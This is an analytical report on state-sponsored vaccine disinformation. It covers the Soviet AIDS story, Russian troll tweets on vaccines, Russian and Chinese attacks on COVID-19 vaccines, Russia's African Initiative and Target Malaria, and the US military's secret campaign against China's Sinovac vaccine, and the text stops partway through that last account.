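# State-sponsored vaccine disinformation and generative AI: methods, past campaigns and measured effects

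## What is state-sponsored vaccine disinformation, and why would a government spread it?

State-sponsored vaccine disinformation is false or misleading content about vaccines that a government, or a firm working for it, spreads to deceive people. Some of it appears under the state's own name, in official media and on diplomats' accounts. Much of the rest comes from invented people and from websites that hide who funds them. The practice is older than COVID-19. *Disinformation and Epidemics* (Bernard, Bowsher and colleagues, 2021) describes how Russian accounts, many tied to a state-linked company, the Internet Research Agency, posted about vaccination in the United States between 2014 and 2017. During the pandemic, Russian and Chinese state media tried to discredit Western vaccines, while the US military secretly tried to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine.

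Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A language model is the kind that writes text and runs chatbots. These campaigns consist of text, pictures and invented identities, which people had to make by hand until recently and which generative AI can now produce.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. Some writers, including Bernard and colleagues, use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes. An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a public believes or does, usually with its sponsor hidden. It need not contain any false statements. Uptake is the share of eligible people who get vaccinated, and coverage is the share of the whole population who do.

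Delaying vaccination is riskier during a pandemic. A child who misses a measles dose in spring can often have it in autumn, but an older person who puts off a COVID-19 vaccine for three months may catch the disease first. Health agencies also know less at the start. Very rare side effects show up only once millions of people have had a new vaccine, so agencies revise their advice in public during the rollout. Reports of a possible link between AstraZeneca's vaccine and rare blood clots, for instance, arrived in March 2021, in the middle of Europe's rollout. An honest revision can look like backtracking to a worried person, and Bernard and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed official health advice less when confusion was high.

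### What moves people towards or away from a vaccine

Vaccine hesitancy is usually defined as delaying or refusing a vaccine when vaccination services are available. The definition comes from *Vaccine hesitancy* (2015), by a working group that advised the World Health Organization (WHO). *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a psychology paper, describes the three drivers the group identified. Confidence is trust in the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, in the people who deliver it, and in the motives of those who recommend it. Complacency is the sense that the disease is not much of a threat. Convenience is whether a person can get to the vaccine.

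Disinformation can affect people's confidence in vaccines, how dangerous they think the disease is, and perhaps what they believe their neighbours think. It has little effect on practical obstacles such as the bus fare to the clinic, which limits how much of any fall in vaccination can be attributed to it. WHO's *Understanding the behavioural and social drivers of vaccine uptake* (2022) criticises existing surveys for often assuming that low coverage results from what people think and feel, and it treats social influences and practical obstacles as separate factors. Coverage can fall without anyone being persuaded against vaccines. For example, the share of the world's infants who received three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine fell from 86% in 2019 to 83% in 2020, which WHO links to the disruption of services during the pandemic.

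WHO has since changed its definition of hesitancy. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), the 2022 version defines it as a state of mind, being "conflicted about, or opposed to, getting vaccinated", and treats what people then do as a separate matter. The older wording remains in common use, but the distinction is important. *Vaccine communication*, a 2026 review, points out that many hesitant people do eventually get vaccinated, though they may do so late or accept only some vaccines. A campaign could therefore make many people more doubtful but prevent far fewer vaccinations than a survey of their doubts would suggest.

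KFF (2021), a health-policy research organisation, asked a nationally representative sample of US adults about their vaccination plans in January 2021 and surveyed the same people again six months later. By then, 54% of those who had wanted to "wait and see" had received at least one dose, compared with 24% of those who had said "definitely not" or "only if required". People who had been waiting often said that friends and relatives had been vaccinated without serious side effects, or that a doctor had advised them to get the vaccine. In the more resistant group, a common reason was that a job or trip required it, so these people had not necessarily been persuaded. People who are waiting are still collecting evidence, and new evidence can change their decision, whereas committed refusers have usually stopped looking.

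This openness can also lead people away from vaccination. By the summer, about one in ten of those who had planned to get the vaccine, or to wait and see, were refusing it or close to refusing it, and many of them gave side effects as the reason. Some mentioned a husband or an acquaintance who had felt ill after the injection. KFF's survey identifies the people whom disinformation would have the best chance of reaching and the fear it would have to exploit, though it does not tie these reversals to disinformation.

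That chance may not last long. Litaker, Lopez Bray and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19 vaccine uptake at six months post vaccine availability in Central Texas*, followed the "moveable middle" among the members of one Texas health insurer. The undecided made up 30.4% of respondents before the rollout, 16.8% just after it began and 2.9% at six months. By then the researchers classed 22 of the remaining 26 people as refusers. I would not rely on that last figure, because only 15.5% of invited members answered and the researchers counted replies such as "time" or a wish for more safety data as refusal. The shrinking middle is the more useful result. If it holds elsewhere, a campaign that starts before a rollout or in its first weeks has many more undecided people to influence than one that starts half a year later.

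### Motives, documented and feared

Motives are harder to establish than actions. Investigators can show what an account posted, but they can show why only if a participant talks, an internal document surfaces, or the posts form a pattern that is hard to explain any other way.

Discrediting a rival's vaccine is the best-supported motive, because participants have admitted to it. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) quotes a senior officer in the operation against Sinovac: "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." The officer said they did not approach it from a public health perspective. According to Reuters' sources, the planners disregarded the harm that ordinary Filipinos might suffer, which is a serious charge but not a claim that they intended that harm.

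A government may also disparage its rivals' vaccines to help sell its own. EEAS (2021), the European Union's diplomatic service, found that Russia and China promoted their own vaccines while casting doubt on Western ones. EEAS is not a neutral source, since the EU was a target, but much of the material it describes was public. The state fund behind Russia's Sputnik V vaccine accused the EU of delaying approval and of running a smear campaign for the drug industry. Russia could not make enough doses at the time, and EEAS suggests that the accusations also helped to explain why the vaccine was so hard to get. Russian state media said little about Chinese vaccines. In Belarus, pro-Kremlin outlets first mocked Western vaccines, then tried to curb anti-vaccine messages once vaccination became a priority in Russia and Belarus. Russia seems to have been competing with Western vaccines more than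 opposing vaccination.

Governments probably spread vaccine disinformation more for influence than for money. Gowda's *State-Sponsored COVID Vaccine Disinformation* describes vaccines as instruments of soft power, and the Philippines shows how valuable that power could be. In a July 2020 speech, President Rodrigo Duterte said he had pleaded with China's leader for early access to a vaccine. Reuters reports that in the same speech he promised to stop challenging China's expansion in the South China Sea.

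Governments also spread false stories to deflect blame for an outbreak. In March 2020 Chinese officials claimed, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought the virus to Wuhan. They also pointed to a US Army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. A US Justice Department complaint alleges that Chinese intelligence operatives built networks of fake accounts to push that story. King's College London describes pro-Kremlin outlets and Chinese officials making similar claims about public health laboratories in former Soviet republics. These stories were not originally about vaccines, but the Pentagon ran its campaign against a vaccine in response to China's claims about the origin of the virus.

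The evidence that governments spread vaccine disinformation to deepen division is indirect. The Russian accounts that Bernard and colleagues describe took both sides of the American vaccine debate, which fits a goal of provoking a quarrel better than a goal of stopping vaccination. An account may also take both sides simply to gain followers. EEAS drew a similar conclusion about division from pro-Kremlin stories that the EU was in "vaccine chaos" and that Brexit had saved Britain from it. *Public health disinformation, conflict, and disease outbreaks*, a review, cites the broader view that disinformation more often aims to disrupt and confuse than to establish a story of its own. This explanation is plausible, but I know of no participant who has confirmed it for vaccines.

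The gravest motive is to damage the health of an adversary's population. DW's *Russia denies allegations over coronavirus disinformation* reports on an internal EEAS document from March 2020 alleging that the Kremlin's overarching aim was "to aggravate the public health crisis in Western countries". The Kremlin's spokesperson called the allegations unfounded and said they lacked specific examples. No COVID-19 vaccine was yet in use, so the document offers little evidence about why a government would spread vaccine disinformation. For now, officials and researchers fear this motive but have not established it.

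Even when a government wants people to refuse only a rival's vaccine, its campaign can make them distrust other vaccines too. Reuters cites academic research that found doubts about one vaccine often spread to others, and the EEAS likewise thought that the attacks of early 2021 fed mistrust of every kind of vaccine.

### The comparison with biological warfare

Bernard and colleagues go further than the other sources here in warning of deliberate harm. They argue that disinformation can achieve both aims of a biological weapon: to spread fear and disruption in a population, and to incapacitate an enemy. The traditional definition also requires a biological agent or the threat of one, but they argue that disinformation can achieve these aims without an agent. It can make a natural outbreak worse by leading people to refuse vaccines, avoid treatment or attack health workers.

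They give three reasons why states made so little use of biological weapons in the twentieth century: a strong norm against them, the difficulty of storing and deploying them, and the fear of retaliation. None of these applies to disinformation, since many states already practise it, it needs no laboratory, and those who have used it have faced few consequences. They therefore propose that the world is entering a fifth era of biological warfare, after four that run from before germ theory to modern molecular biology.

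The argument about restraints seems good to me, but the evidence that anything of the kind has happened is much weaker. Bernard and colleagues note that measles cases rose by 30% worldwide after 2016 and link the rise directly to an anti-vaccine movement that Russian accounts had amplified. They don't estimate what would have happened without those accounts. The movement also had older sources of support, including Andrew Wakefield's discredited paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Their other main case is Ebola. Rumours in the Democratic Republic of the Congo helped to keep the disease spreading and to provoke violence against health workers, but Bernard and colleagues concede that there was no evidence of an organised disinformation campaign. The case shows how much damage rumours can do in an epidemic, but not whether a foreign state could produce or steer them.

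The paper's position on intent also shifts. Midway through, it says that the campaigns "appear untargeted at public health at present" and calls the return of measles a side effect. In the conclusion, it says that arguments about unintended consequences "increasingly lack credibility", and it is not clear what changed. Perhaps effects alone are meant to justify the label of biological warfare. But the label would then also cover Wakefield, and the US officials whom the paper criticises for telling their own citizens in 2020 that the pandemic would go away by itself, which few people would accept.

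*Comprehensive security, disinformation, and COVID-19* also complicates the warfare reading. It argues that foreign states do exploit distrust, but that the distrust is often home-grown, and a government that treats it as a foreign attack may neglect its citizens' reasons for it. *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy* (Leonforte, Nicosia and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 137 countries that associated foreign disinformation with falling vaccination coverage. This association doesn't establish that disinformation caused the decline, since weak institutions might both invite foreign campaigns and reduce coverage. I think we can conclude only that if a government wanted to worsen an epidemic, disinformation would be a cheap way to do it, with few restraints.

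### Where the line is hard to draw

Much of the material in these campaigns is true. EEAS describes Russian and Chinese outlets repeating real news reports of deaths after the Pfizer vaccine in Norway and Spain but leaving out the context. When a country vaccinates its oldest and frailest people first, some of them will die of other causes in the following days, so a list of those deaths without this context misleads even if every entry is accurate. *Infodemics and infodemiology* discusses the Council of Europe's term for information that is based on reality but used to do harm, "malinformation". If the sender means to deceive, it also fits the wider definition of disinformation. The text alone doesn't show intent, because a local newspaper and a foreign state broadcaster can run the same headline. Accurate but misleading stories also spread on Facebook with no state involved.

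Sincere doubters make state disinformation harder to identify. Anti-vaccine communities in the United States picked up memes from Russia-linked accounts and shared them widely, according to Bernard and colleagues. A mother who passes one on because she is worried about her child would not see herself as part of an influence operation. She is spreading misinformation, even though the same meme was disinformation when the fake account posted it. Counting all such posts as the work of a foreign state overstates the campaign and insults many people. It is also easy to mistake a campaign's posts for sincere doubt when the campaign borrows doubts already in circulation.

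Some governments openly question vaccines to their own citizens. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025 and has voiced such doubts in office. Open policy of this kind may affect uptake more than any network of fake accounts, because it has the authority of the state and can change what doctors recommend. It differs from a covert campaign because the public knows who is speaking, and journalists, courts and voters can demand reasons. The official Sputnik V account on Twitter falls somewhere between the two. It advertised the vaccine under the vaccine's own name but also, according to the EEAS, repeated disinformation about a Western conspiracy against it.

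## How have Russia, China and other states tried to discredit vaccines and health programmes?

The Soviet Union's campaign to blame the United States for AIDS is better documented than any later one, and later campaigns have reused its methods and central claim. Since then, Russia and China have attacked particular vaccines, and Russia has also attacked Western health programmes in Africa. Some of these campaigns are known from the sponsor's own telegrams, while others are linked to a government only because they seem too large to be the work of amateurs. The evidence about their effects is poor in every case.

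### The Soviet story about AIDS

On 17 July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot* printed an anonymous letter on its front page under the headline "AIDS May Invade India". The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that the Pentagon had developed the AIDS germ at Fort Detrick and warned that similar experiments in Pakistan could soon bring the disease to India. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, by the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, describes *Patriot* as a known front for disinformation by the KGB, the Soviet security service.

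Two years later the KGB began to cite the letter as evidence. In a telegram of 7 September 1985 it asked Bulgarian state security to help convince people abroad that AIDS had come from secret American weapons experiments, saying that the Indian press had already published facts pointing that way. On 30 October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran an article, "Panic in the West", which relied on the same letter, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023). Investigators call this method laundering, in which an agency plants a claim in an outlet that looks independent and then quotes the outlet. Readers who looked for the source of this claim could trace it only to an Indian newspaper.

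East Germany's security service, the Stasi, helped to make the story appear scientific, and called its part of the campaign Operation Denver. The name "Operation Infektion", which many journalists use, does not appear in the files that Selvage and Nehring examined. In September 1986 the Stasi promised the Bulgarians a scientific study proving that AIDS came from American weapons research. Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Germany, and his wife Lilli, also a scientist, wrote the study, which argued that the US military had built HIV from two other viruses, one of which infected sheep. A brochure containing the study circulated that summer at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare, Zimbabwe, and within weeks newspapers in Africa, India and elsewhere were repeating the claim. Bulgarian and Czechoslovak agents worked on a smaller scale around US bases, spreading leaflets that accused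 American soldiers of infecting the local population.

A Stasi officer hinted that his service had helped to copy and distribute the brochure. It is unclear how far the Stasi influenced the research. Segal always said that he had started on his own initiative, and about 90% of the files of the Stasi's foreign branch disappeared in 1989–90.

Even so, the attribution is stronger than for any later campaign. It rests on KGB telegrams that Nehring found in a Bulgarian archive and on a 1992 admission by Russian intelligence. The main gap is that the earliest conclusive document dates from September 1985, so the KGB's authorship of the 1983 letter is a good inference but not proven.

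In the MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, Selvage recalls that Dan Rather reported the Soviet accusation on the CBS Evening News in 1987 without asking the US government for a response. That same year, the KGB told the Bulgarians that it had spread its version widely. The KGB had reason to exaggerate its success, but the CBS broadcast suggests that the claim was at least partly true.

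The story's effect on people's health is much less certain. Selvage points to studies in which believers in conspiracy theories about the origin of HIV were less likely to practise safe sex, get tested or take effective medicine, but a general distrust of doctors could produce both the belief and the behaviour. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki and the health minister came to accept several theories from the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick, and promoted unproven remedies. By one estimate, the resulting delay in antiretroviral treatment contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. Selvage and Nehring hold the KGB and the Stasi partly responsible for the harm that AIDS conspiracy theories did, which seems fair. But the South African estimate should not be treated as the death toll of a KGB campaign, because it covers the whole delay and Mbeki had accepted other theories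 too.

### Russian trolls in the American vaccine debate

By 2014, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, was running Twitter accounts in the names of invented US citizens. *Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2018) examined what these "trolls" and automated accounts, or bots, posted about vaccines. The attribution of the troll accounts is fairly strong because investigators had already linked them to the company, which a US grand jury indicted over its interference in the 2016 election.

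The researchers used 1,793,690 tweets collected between 14 July 2014 and 26 September 2017. They compared how often different kinds of account tweeted about vaccination with the rate for average users. They also read the tweets under #VaccinateUS, which they could link uniquely to the Internet Research Agency's accounts.

Trolls, sophisticated bots and "content polluters" (accounts that spread malware and unsolicited advertising) all tweeted about vaccines at higher rates than average users. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the groups behaved alike, was 102.0 for the trolls, 28.6 for the sophisticated bots and 7.0 for the content polluters. The abstract gives a p-value below 0.001 for all three. With one degree of freedom, however, a chi-squared of 7.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, so the evidence for content polluters is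 weaker than reported.

Some other accounts in the data were more anti-vaccine than the trolls. Content polluters shared anti-vaccine messages 75% more than average users, and the researchers suspect that they used the messages as bait for advertisements and malicious links. Some of the automated hostility to vaccines on Twitter was therefore probably motivated by profit. Accounts that the researchers could not classify also leaned against vaccines, and nobody has identified the people behind them.

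The trolls argued both sides. Broniatowski and colleagues classed 43% of the #VaccinateUS tweets as favouring vaccination, 38% as opposing it and 19% as neutral. The trolls used awkward English, kept to generalities and often ended with a provocative question. They also tied vaccines to American political quarrels. In a tweet quoted by Inverse, one complained that "only the elite get 'clean' #vaccines". Broniatowski thought this theme was peculiar to the Russian accounts, since ordinary opponents of vaccination did not talk that way. The tweets in favour could be just as hostile. One quoted by Relias Media reads, "You can't fix stupidity. Let them die from measles".

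The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Polarizing Tweets by Russian Trolls on Vaccination Targeted Groups in 2016* describes a second study, which examined how the trolls' vaccine messages differed between fake personas. Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson analysed the company's whole Twitter output from 2015 to 2017, some 2.8 million tweets from 2,689 accounts. They used software to group the accounts by topic and language, and found nine types of persona. Among accounts posing as Trump supporters, 17% mentioned vaccines at least once, and more than half of their tweets about vaccines opposed vaccination. Only 2% of the accounts posing as liberal opponents of Trump mentioned vaccines, and their tweets on the subject were mostly neutral or favourable. About 11% of the accounts imitating African Americans mentioned vaccines, with slightly more negative tweets than positive ones.

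This gives the two-sided pattern another explanation, because an account posing as a Trump supporter from Texas is more believable if it expresses opinions, including on vaccines. Walter and colleagues concluded that the accounts used vaccines both to sow discord and to develop their personas. *Identifying and Analyzing Health-Related Themes in Disinformation* supports the idea that vaccines were one subject among many, since it found trolls discussing topics ranging from weight loss to prescription drugs.

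The campaign was also small. Walter's team found 1,968 polarised tweets about vaccines, or roughly one in every 1,400 that the company sent. Twitter's spokesperson told the medical news site STAT, in an article that KQED republished as *America’s Vaccine Wars Stoked By Russian Bots and Troll Armies*, that many users may never have seen tweets from malicious accounts before the platform suspended them. Broniatowski worried that tweets split evenly for and against vaccination make opposition look far more common than it is, because most Americans support vaccination. Julie Leask, who studies vaccine refusal at the University of Sydney, doubted that a few tweets from bots would change what parents decide, because such decisions depend on beliefs, experience and a community's idea of a good parent. Neither Walter's team nor Broniatowski's measured whether anyone who saw the tweets went on to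 refuse a vaccine.

### The campaigns against COVID-19 vaccines

During the pandemic, Russia had its own vaccine to sell, and Russian outlets took one side, promoting Sputnik V and attacking Western vaccines. Besides the state media and Sputnik V's official Twitter account, the US State Department identified three websites, New Eastern Outlook, News Front and Oriental Review, as key sources of disinformation about Western vaccines. US officials have tied such sites to Russian intelligence, but Gowda does not give the evidence for that link and reports only that the department called them Russian "proxy sites". He describes a wider Russian and Chinese effort that exaggerated side effects, reported deaths that had not happened, contradicted itself about how Western regulators approved vaccines, and made personal attacks on drug-company executives. Russian outlets also told Latin American and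 African audiences that Sputnik V was far superior to its rivals. The three sites had few regular readers, and the State Department worried more about social media users sharing their stories. Gowda does not estimate how many users did so or whether it affected vaccination. A marketing firm, Fazze, also recruited influencers to attack Western vaccines for a client nobody has publicly identified.

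The Chinese campaign has been described in more detail but is harder to attribute. In February 2021 Graphika, a social media analysis company, reported on a network of thousands of fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. According to Frontline's *Chinese Spam Network Aims to Discredit U.S. COVID Vaccine and Response* (2021), the network first appeared in 2018, attacking an exiled Chinese billionaire and Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. It began defending China's handling of the pandemic in February 2020 and ridiculing the American response that June. Two videos from January 2021 suggested without evidence that the Pfizer vaccine was unsafe. One narrator said that the vaccine's safety "was in doubt, but it was quickly approved". The network was focusing more on the United States around the time that China's Sinovac vaccine had disappointing trial results in Brazil, so rivalry is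 a plausible motive.

Many of the accounts seem to have come from "like farms", businesses that sell fake engagement. Some Facebook pages had posted in Bengali before switching to Chinese. One Twitter account, dormant since 2009, added a profile photograph and in January 2020 began posting the network's videos and replying to celebrities. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman and China's ambassadors to Iran, France, Panama and the Dominican Republic retweeted it, though not necessarily its posts about vaccines. The retweets were valuable to the network because its accounts mostly had few followers and were short-lived. YouTube alone deleted more than 20,000 of the network's accounts in 2020.

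Graphika linked the accounts because they posted the same videos, interacted with other fake accounts created around the same time, and became active again after years of silence. Ben Nimmo, who co-wrote the report, said that Graphika could not determine who was behind the accounts, though he thought the bulk purchases and daily output of videos suggested an organised, funded effort. Other researchers told Frontline that it is often hard to distinguish the Communist Party's campaigns from those of nationalist citizens. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond to Frontline's questions. The voiceovers contained grammatical mistakes and pronounced "U.S." as "us", and Nimmo concluded that the operators were "still not very good at what they do".

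The evidence against Iran is much weaker. Gowda says that Iranian outlets were "following close on [the] heels" of the Russian ones, but he names no outlet, claim or audience. His account shows that an American observer saw Iran as a participant, but it doesn't give enough detail to judge what Iran did.

### The African Initiative and Target Malaria

The Russian news agency African Initiative began work in September 2023, a few weeks after Yevgeny Prigozhin died. Prigozhin had run the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency, and Moscow was replacing his operations in Africa. In February 2024 the U.S. State Department said that Russia's intelligence services were giving the agency material support and guidance. The department named the chief editor, Artem Kureyev, and said that some staff had come from Prigozhin's disintegrating businesses. The agency already had offices in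 the capitals of Burkina Faso and Mali.

European governments reached similar conclusions. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, judged that Russian intelligence services "likely" directed African Initiative's activities, according to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*. On 12 June 2025 Viginum published a joint report on the agency with the British foreign ministry and the EU's diplomatic service, according to EEAS's *African initiative* (2025). Britain then imposed sanctions on three of the agency's leaders. Its foreign ministry called the agency a "content mill" that Russia had set up and funded and that employed Russian intelligence officers, and accused it of reckless attempts to undermine lifesaving health programmes, according to Daily Excelsior's *UK sanctions Russian spies, hackers for ‘malicious’ cyber activity*. The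 legal ground for listing the agency itself was destabilising Ukraine, according to a notice from the Government of Jersey (2025), whose statement of reasons does not mention health. All three governments are opponents of Russia and may have shared intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

African Initiative did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the French findings. Shepparton News reports that Moscow has rejected Britain's repeated accusations of malign activity as politically motivated. This denial is general, much like the Kremlin's response to the EU in March 2020, and does not address the specific claims about health programmes.

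According to the State Department, one of the agency's first major campaigns targeted Western health programmes, beginning with disinformation about an outbreak of a mosquito-borne viral disease. The department predicted that conspiracy theories about Western drug companies and charities would follow. The agency's Telegram audience was modest, at 70,000 followers across all its channels according to Euronews (2025), and Viginum warned against overestimating its influence. The agency also worked offline, through journalism schools, press trips and conferences.

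In Burkina Faso the main target of such attacks was Target Malaria, a research project funded by the Gates Foundation. Its long-term aim is to suppress malaria mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of an insect's offspring inherit instead of the usual half. The project had not yet released any gene-drive mosquitoes. Its first release, in 2019, was of several thousand sterile males near the village of Bana. From late 2023 social media users accused Bill Gates of using the research as a cover for population control, and influencers with large followings claimed that the project's mosquitoes had caused a deadly outbreak of dengue fever. The claim makes no biological sense, because different mosquito species carry malaria and dengue. In 2024 the news agency AFP found fake accounts that posted pro-Russian material and accused the project of using mosquitoes as biological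 weapons.

One of the influencers, the French-Togolese activist Egountchi Behanzin, has more than 600,000 followers. In the New York Times article *Russia's Latest Target in Africa*, Peltier asked him for evidence that disease had increased after the release, and he could not provide any. Behanzin denies taking Russian money or belonging to a Russian campaign. He had also claimed that the researchers tricked illiterate village leaders, but the elders of Bana told the newspaper that they had read and signed a contract. The imam said that malaria had declined, perhaps because the researchers had taught people to remove mosquito breeding grounds.

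The attacks also extended to vaccines. WHO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report* (2024), a weekly brief on health rumours in Africa, noted that national media in Burkina Faso were giving airtime to people known for disinformation about the malaria vaccine. It also reported that a coalition of activists had held a press conference to demand an end to the mosquito experiments. The brief counted only three posts, with 227 likes and 12 comments in total. The audience may have been much larger, because the count excludes WhatsApp and private Facebook groups, and one page that carried the coalition's speech had 483,000 followers. Neither WHO nor Peltier measured whether fewer parents accepted the vaccine.

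Target Malaria had approval from two national agencies and an ethics committee to release male mosquitoes that father mostly sons. On 11 August 2025 its researchers released about 16,000 of them. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* calls the release the first of its kind in Africa (Kupferschmidt, 2025). A week later police searched the laboratory, and on 22 August the government ended the project. Scientists destroyed their remaining mosquitoes, and officials sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

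T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) blames Russia in its subtitle, "How Russia Doomed a Vital Scientific Initiative in Africa", but the article supports a weaker conclusion. Joseph Siegle of the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, which the US Defense Department funds, told the outlet that it was reasonable to assume that Russian agents had been active in the campaign, but that nobody knows exactly how Burkina Faso's military government makes decisions. That government, which took power promising self-reliance, had its own reasons to dislike a Western project. Local activists had opposed Target Malaria almost from the beginning, and one coalition publicly demanded its suspension on the day of the release. The timing also weakens the case that disinformation alone caused the shutdown, because the research minister visited the laboratory and voiced support in March 2024, when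 the online attacks were well under way, and the regulators gave their approval more than a year later. Russian disinformation may have made the shutdown easier to justify, but the evidence does not show that the project would otherwise have survived.

### Techniques that recur

These campaigns usually built on a real grievance. In 1983, before the KGB's campaign was properly under way, some gay Americans already suspected their government of creating AIDS, after decades of discrimination and a callous official response to the epidemic. Similar theories later spread among African Americans, who had good reason to distrust public health officials. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service had watched syphilis progress in Black sharecroppers at Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them effectively, even after penicillin became available. The KGB adopted the existing suspicion and named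 Fort Detrick as the place where the virus was supposedly made. In Africa, it exploited resentment of Western scientists' correct claim that HIV had originated on the continent, which many Africans heard as an accusation.

The attacks on Target Malaria could draw on similar grievances. Colonial governments had forced Africans into medical campaigns against sleeping sickness and other diseases, and COVID-19 vaccines reached the continent late. Burkina Faso had also tried genetically modified cotton, which some farmers blamed for poorer quality and higher costs before the country abandoned it. When scientists explain that malaria mosquitoes do not carry dengue, they answer the false claim but do not address these grievances.

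Sponsors also hide where their messages come from. *Spinning the Globe* (Klyszcz and Potsepp, 2026) divides Russia's channels into official ones such as embassies, state-controlled media such as Sputnik, and covert outlets under intelligence control. African Initiative fits more than one category because it posts through accounts that carry its name and others that don't. Some operators impersonate trusted news organisations. In 2020 a Twitter account in a China-friendly network posed as Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, and praised China's gifts of protective equipment to Italy. Another account imitated the Associated Press and presented a photograph of body bags from a 2006 earthquake in Indonesia as proof that Taiwan was concealing COVID-19 deaths.

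Local people can sound like the audience they are addressing, which the trolls never managed. African Initiative recruits African journalists and bloggers, and the Russian state broadcaster RT signed a partnership in 2023 with Afrique Média, a Cameroonian television channel that now has more than a million subscribers on YouTube. Klyszcz and Potsepp find that Russian operations depend heavily on such networks. Using local people also makes campaigns much harder to investigate, because a person may repeat a sponsor's message for money, out of conviction or without knowing that a sponsor exists. Athandiwe Saba of Code for Africa, a non-profit that traces disinformation, told Peltier that these stories usually lead back to someone close to the Russian government. But Ali Tapsoba, one of Target Malaria's leading critics in Burkina Faso, was calling for a moratorium on gene drives at a UN meeting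 in 2018, five years before African Initiative existed. A campaign can also use people it never recruited. For example, an influencer who posts pro-Russian content has shared the views of activists like him.

Russian trolls are well documented arguing both sides of the American vaccine debate, where they already had fake personas on the left and the right. This tactic is less common than their fame might suggest. The KGB, the pro-Chinese network and the attackers of Target Malaria each pushed a single line. That makes sense if the aim is to discredit a particular country, product or project, since praising the target would work against it.

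Russia and China have also adapted old stories to new diseases. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014, Russian outlets reused the HIV story, accusing the United States, Britain and apartheid-era South Africa of having engineered Ebola to kill Africans. In 2018 the French edition of Sputnik was still citing Segal on Fort Detrick, and other Russian media were accusing an American-funded laboratory in Georgia of testing biological weapons on Georgians. Chinese officials blamed COVID-19 on Fort Detrick, the same site the KGB had named in its HIV story. Frontline counted 24 online stories mentioning the theory in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, between March 2020 and early February 2021.

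## How did the US military's campaign against China's vaccine work?

In the spring of 2020, soon after Chinese officials began blaming the US Army for COVID-19, the US military started a secret campaign against the masks, test kits and vaccines that China was offering to other countries. Until mid-2021, soldiers and contractors ran fake accounts aimed first at the Philippines and then at Central Asia and the Middle East. Reuters revealed the campaign on 14 June 2024 after interviewing more than two dozen people, including current and former US officials and military contractors. Reuters did not name the insiders it quoted, but the Pentagon has since admitted the central claim, that it sent Filipinos messages questioning the safety and effectiveness of China's Sinovac vaccine.

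### Approval over the diplomats' objections

The campaign depended on a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019. Until then, the military needed approval from embassy officials to run a psychological operation in a country in peacetime. Esper's order gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which let commanders bypass the State Department in operations against them. That year, Congress also passed a spending bill that explicitly allowed clandestine influence operations away from any battlefield.

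Rivalry with China over vaccine supply motivated the campaign. In May 2020 President Xi Jinping promised that China's future vaccine would be a "global public good". The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, put Americans first and did not limit what manufacturers could charge developing countries for the remaining doses. Duterte pleaded for early access that July, and China's foreign minister granted the Philippines priority within days. US commanders feared that Cambodia and Malaysia might also move closer to Beijing. An officer directly involved in the campaign told Reuters that the United States had done a poor job of sharing vaccines with its partners, "so what was left to us was to throw shade on China's".

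General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors to respond. He wanted people in the region to know where the virus had come from and to be sceptical of Chinese vaccines, which were still untested. At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected, arguing in Zoom calls with the Pentagon that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. One former diplomat recalled asking whether a psychological operation was worth the risk when relations with Manila were "hanging from a thread". Before 2019 such opposition might have stopped the plan, but the Pentagon could now overrule it.

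So the planners were warned before they began, though the objections Reuters quotes were about public fear and the alliance, not about people later refusing vaccines. Braga turned to psychological-warfare soldiers and contractors at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida. The main contractor was General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a unit of the defence company General Dynamics.

### The messages and the fears they used

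Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, then Twitter, that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation in the Philippines. Almost all dated from the summer of 2020. The accounts posed as Filipinos and used the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". A typical post from July 2020 combined a picture of a syringe, a Chinese flag and a rising curve of infections with the claim that people should not trust a vaccine from the country the virus had come from. Another read, "From China — PPE, Face Mask, Vaccine: FAKE. But the Coronavirus is real."

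In July 2020 it was reasonable to be cautious about an untested vaccine, but not to call it fake. The World Health Organization later approved Sinovac's vaccine, although it proved less effective than Pfizer's and Moderna's. The posts could work without a medical argument because they relied on a distrust of China that many Filipinos already felt, most recently over Beijing's aggressive behaviour in the South China Sea. They began months before Sinovac's vaccine became available in the Philippines in March 2021, while many Filipinos were probably still making up their minds.

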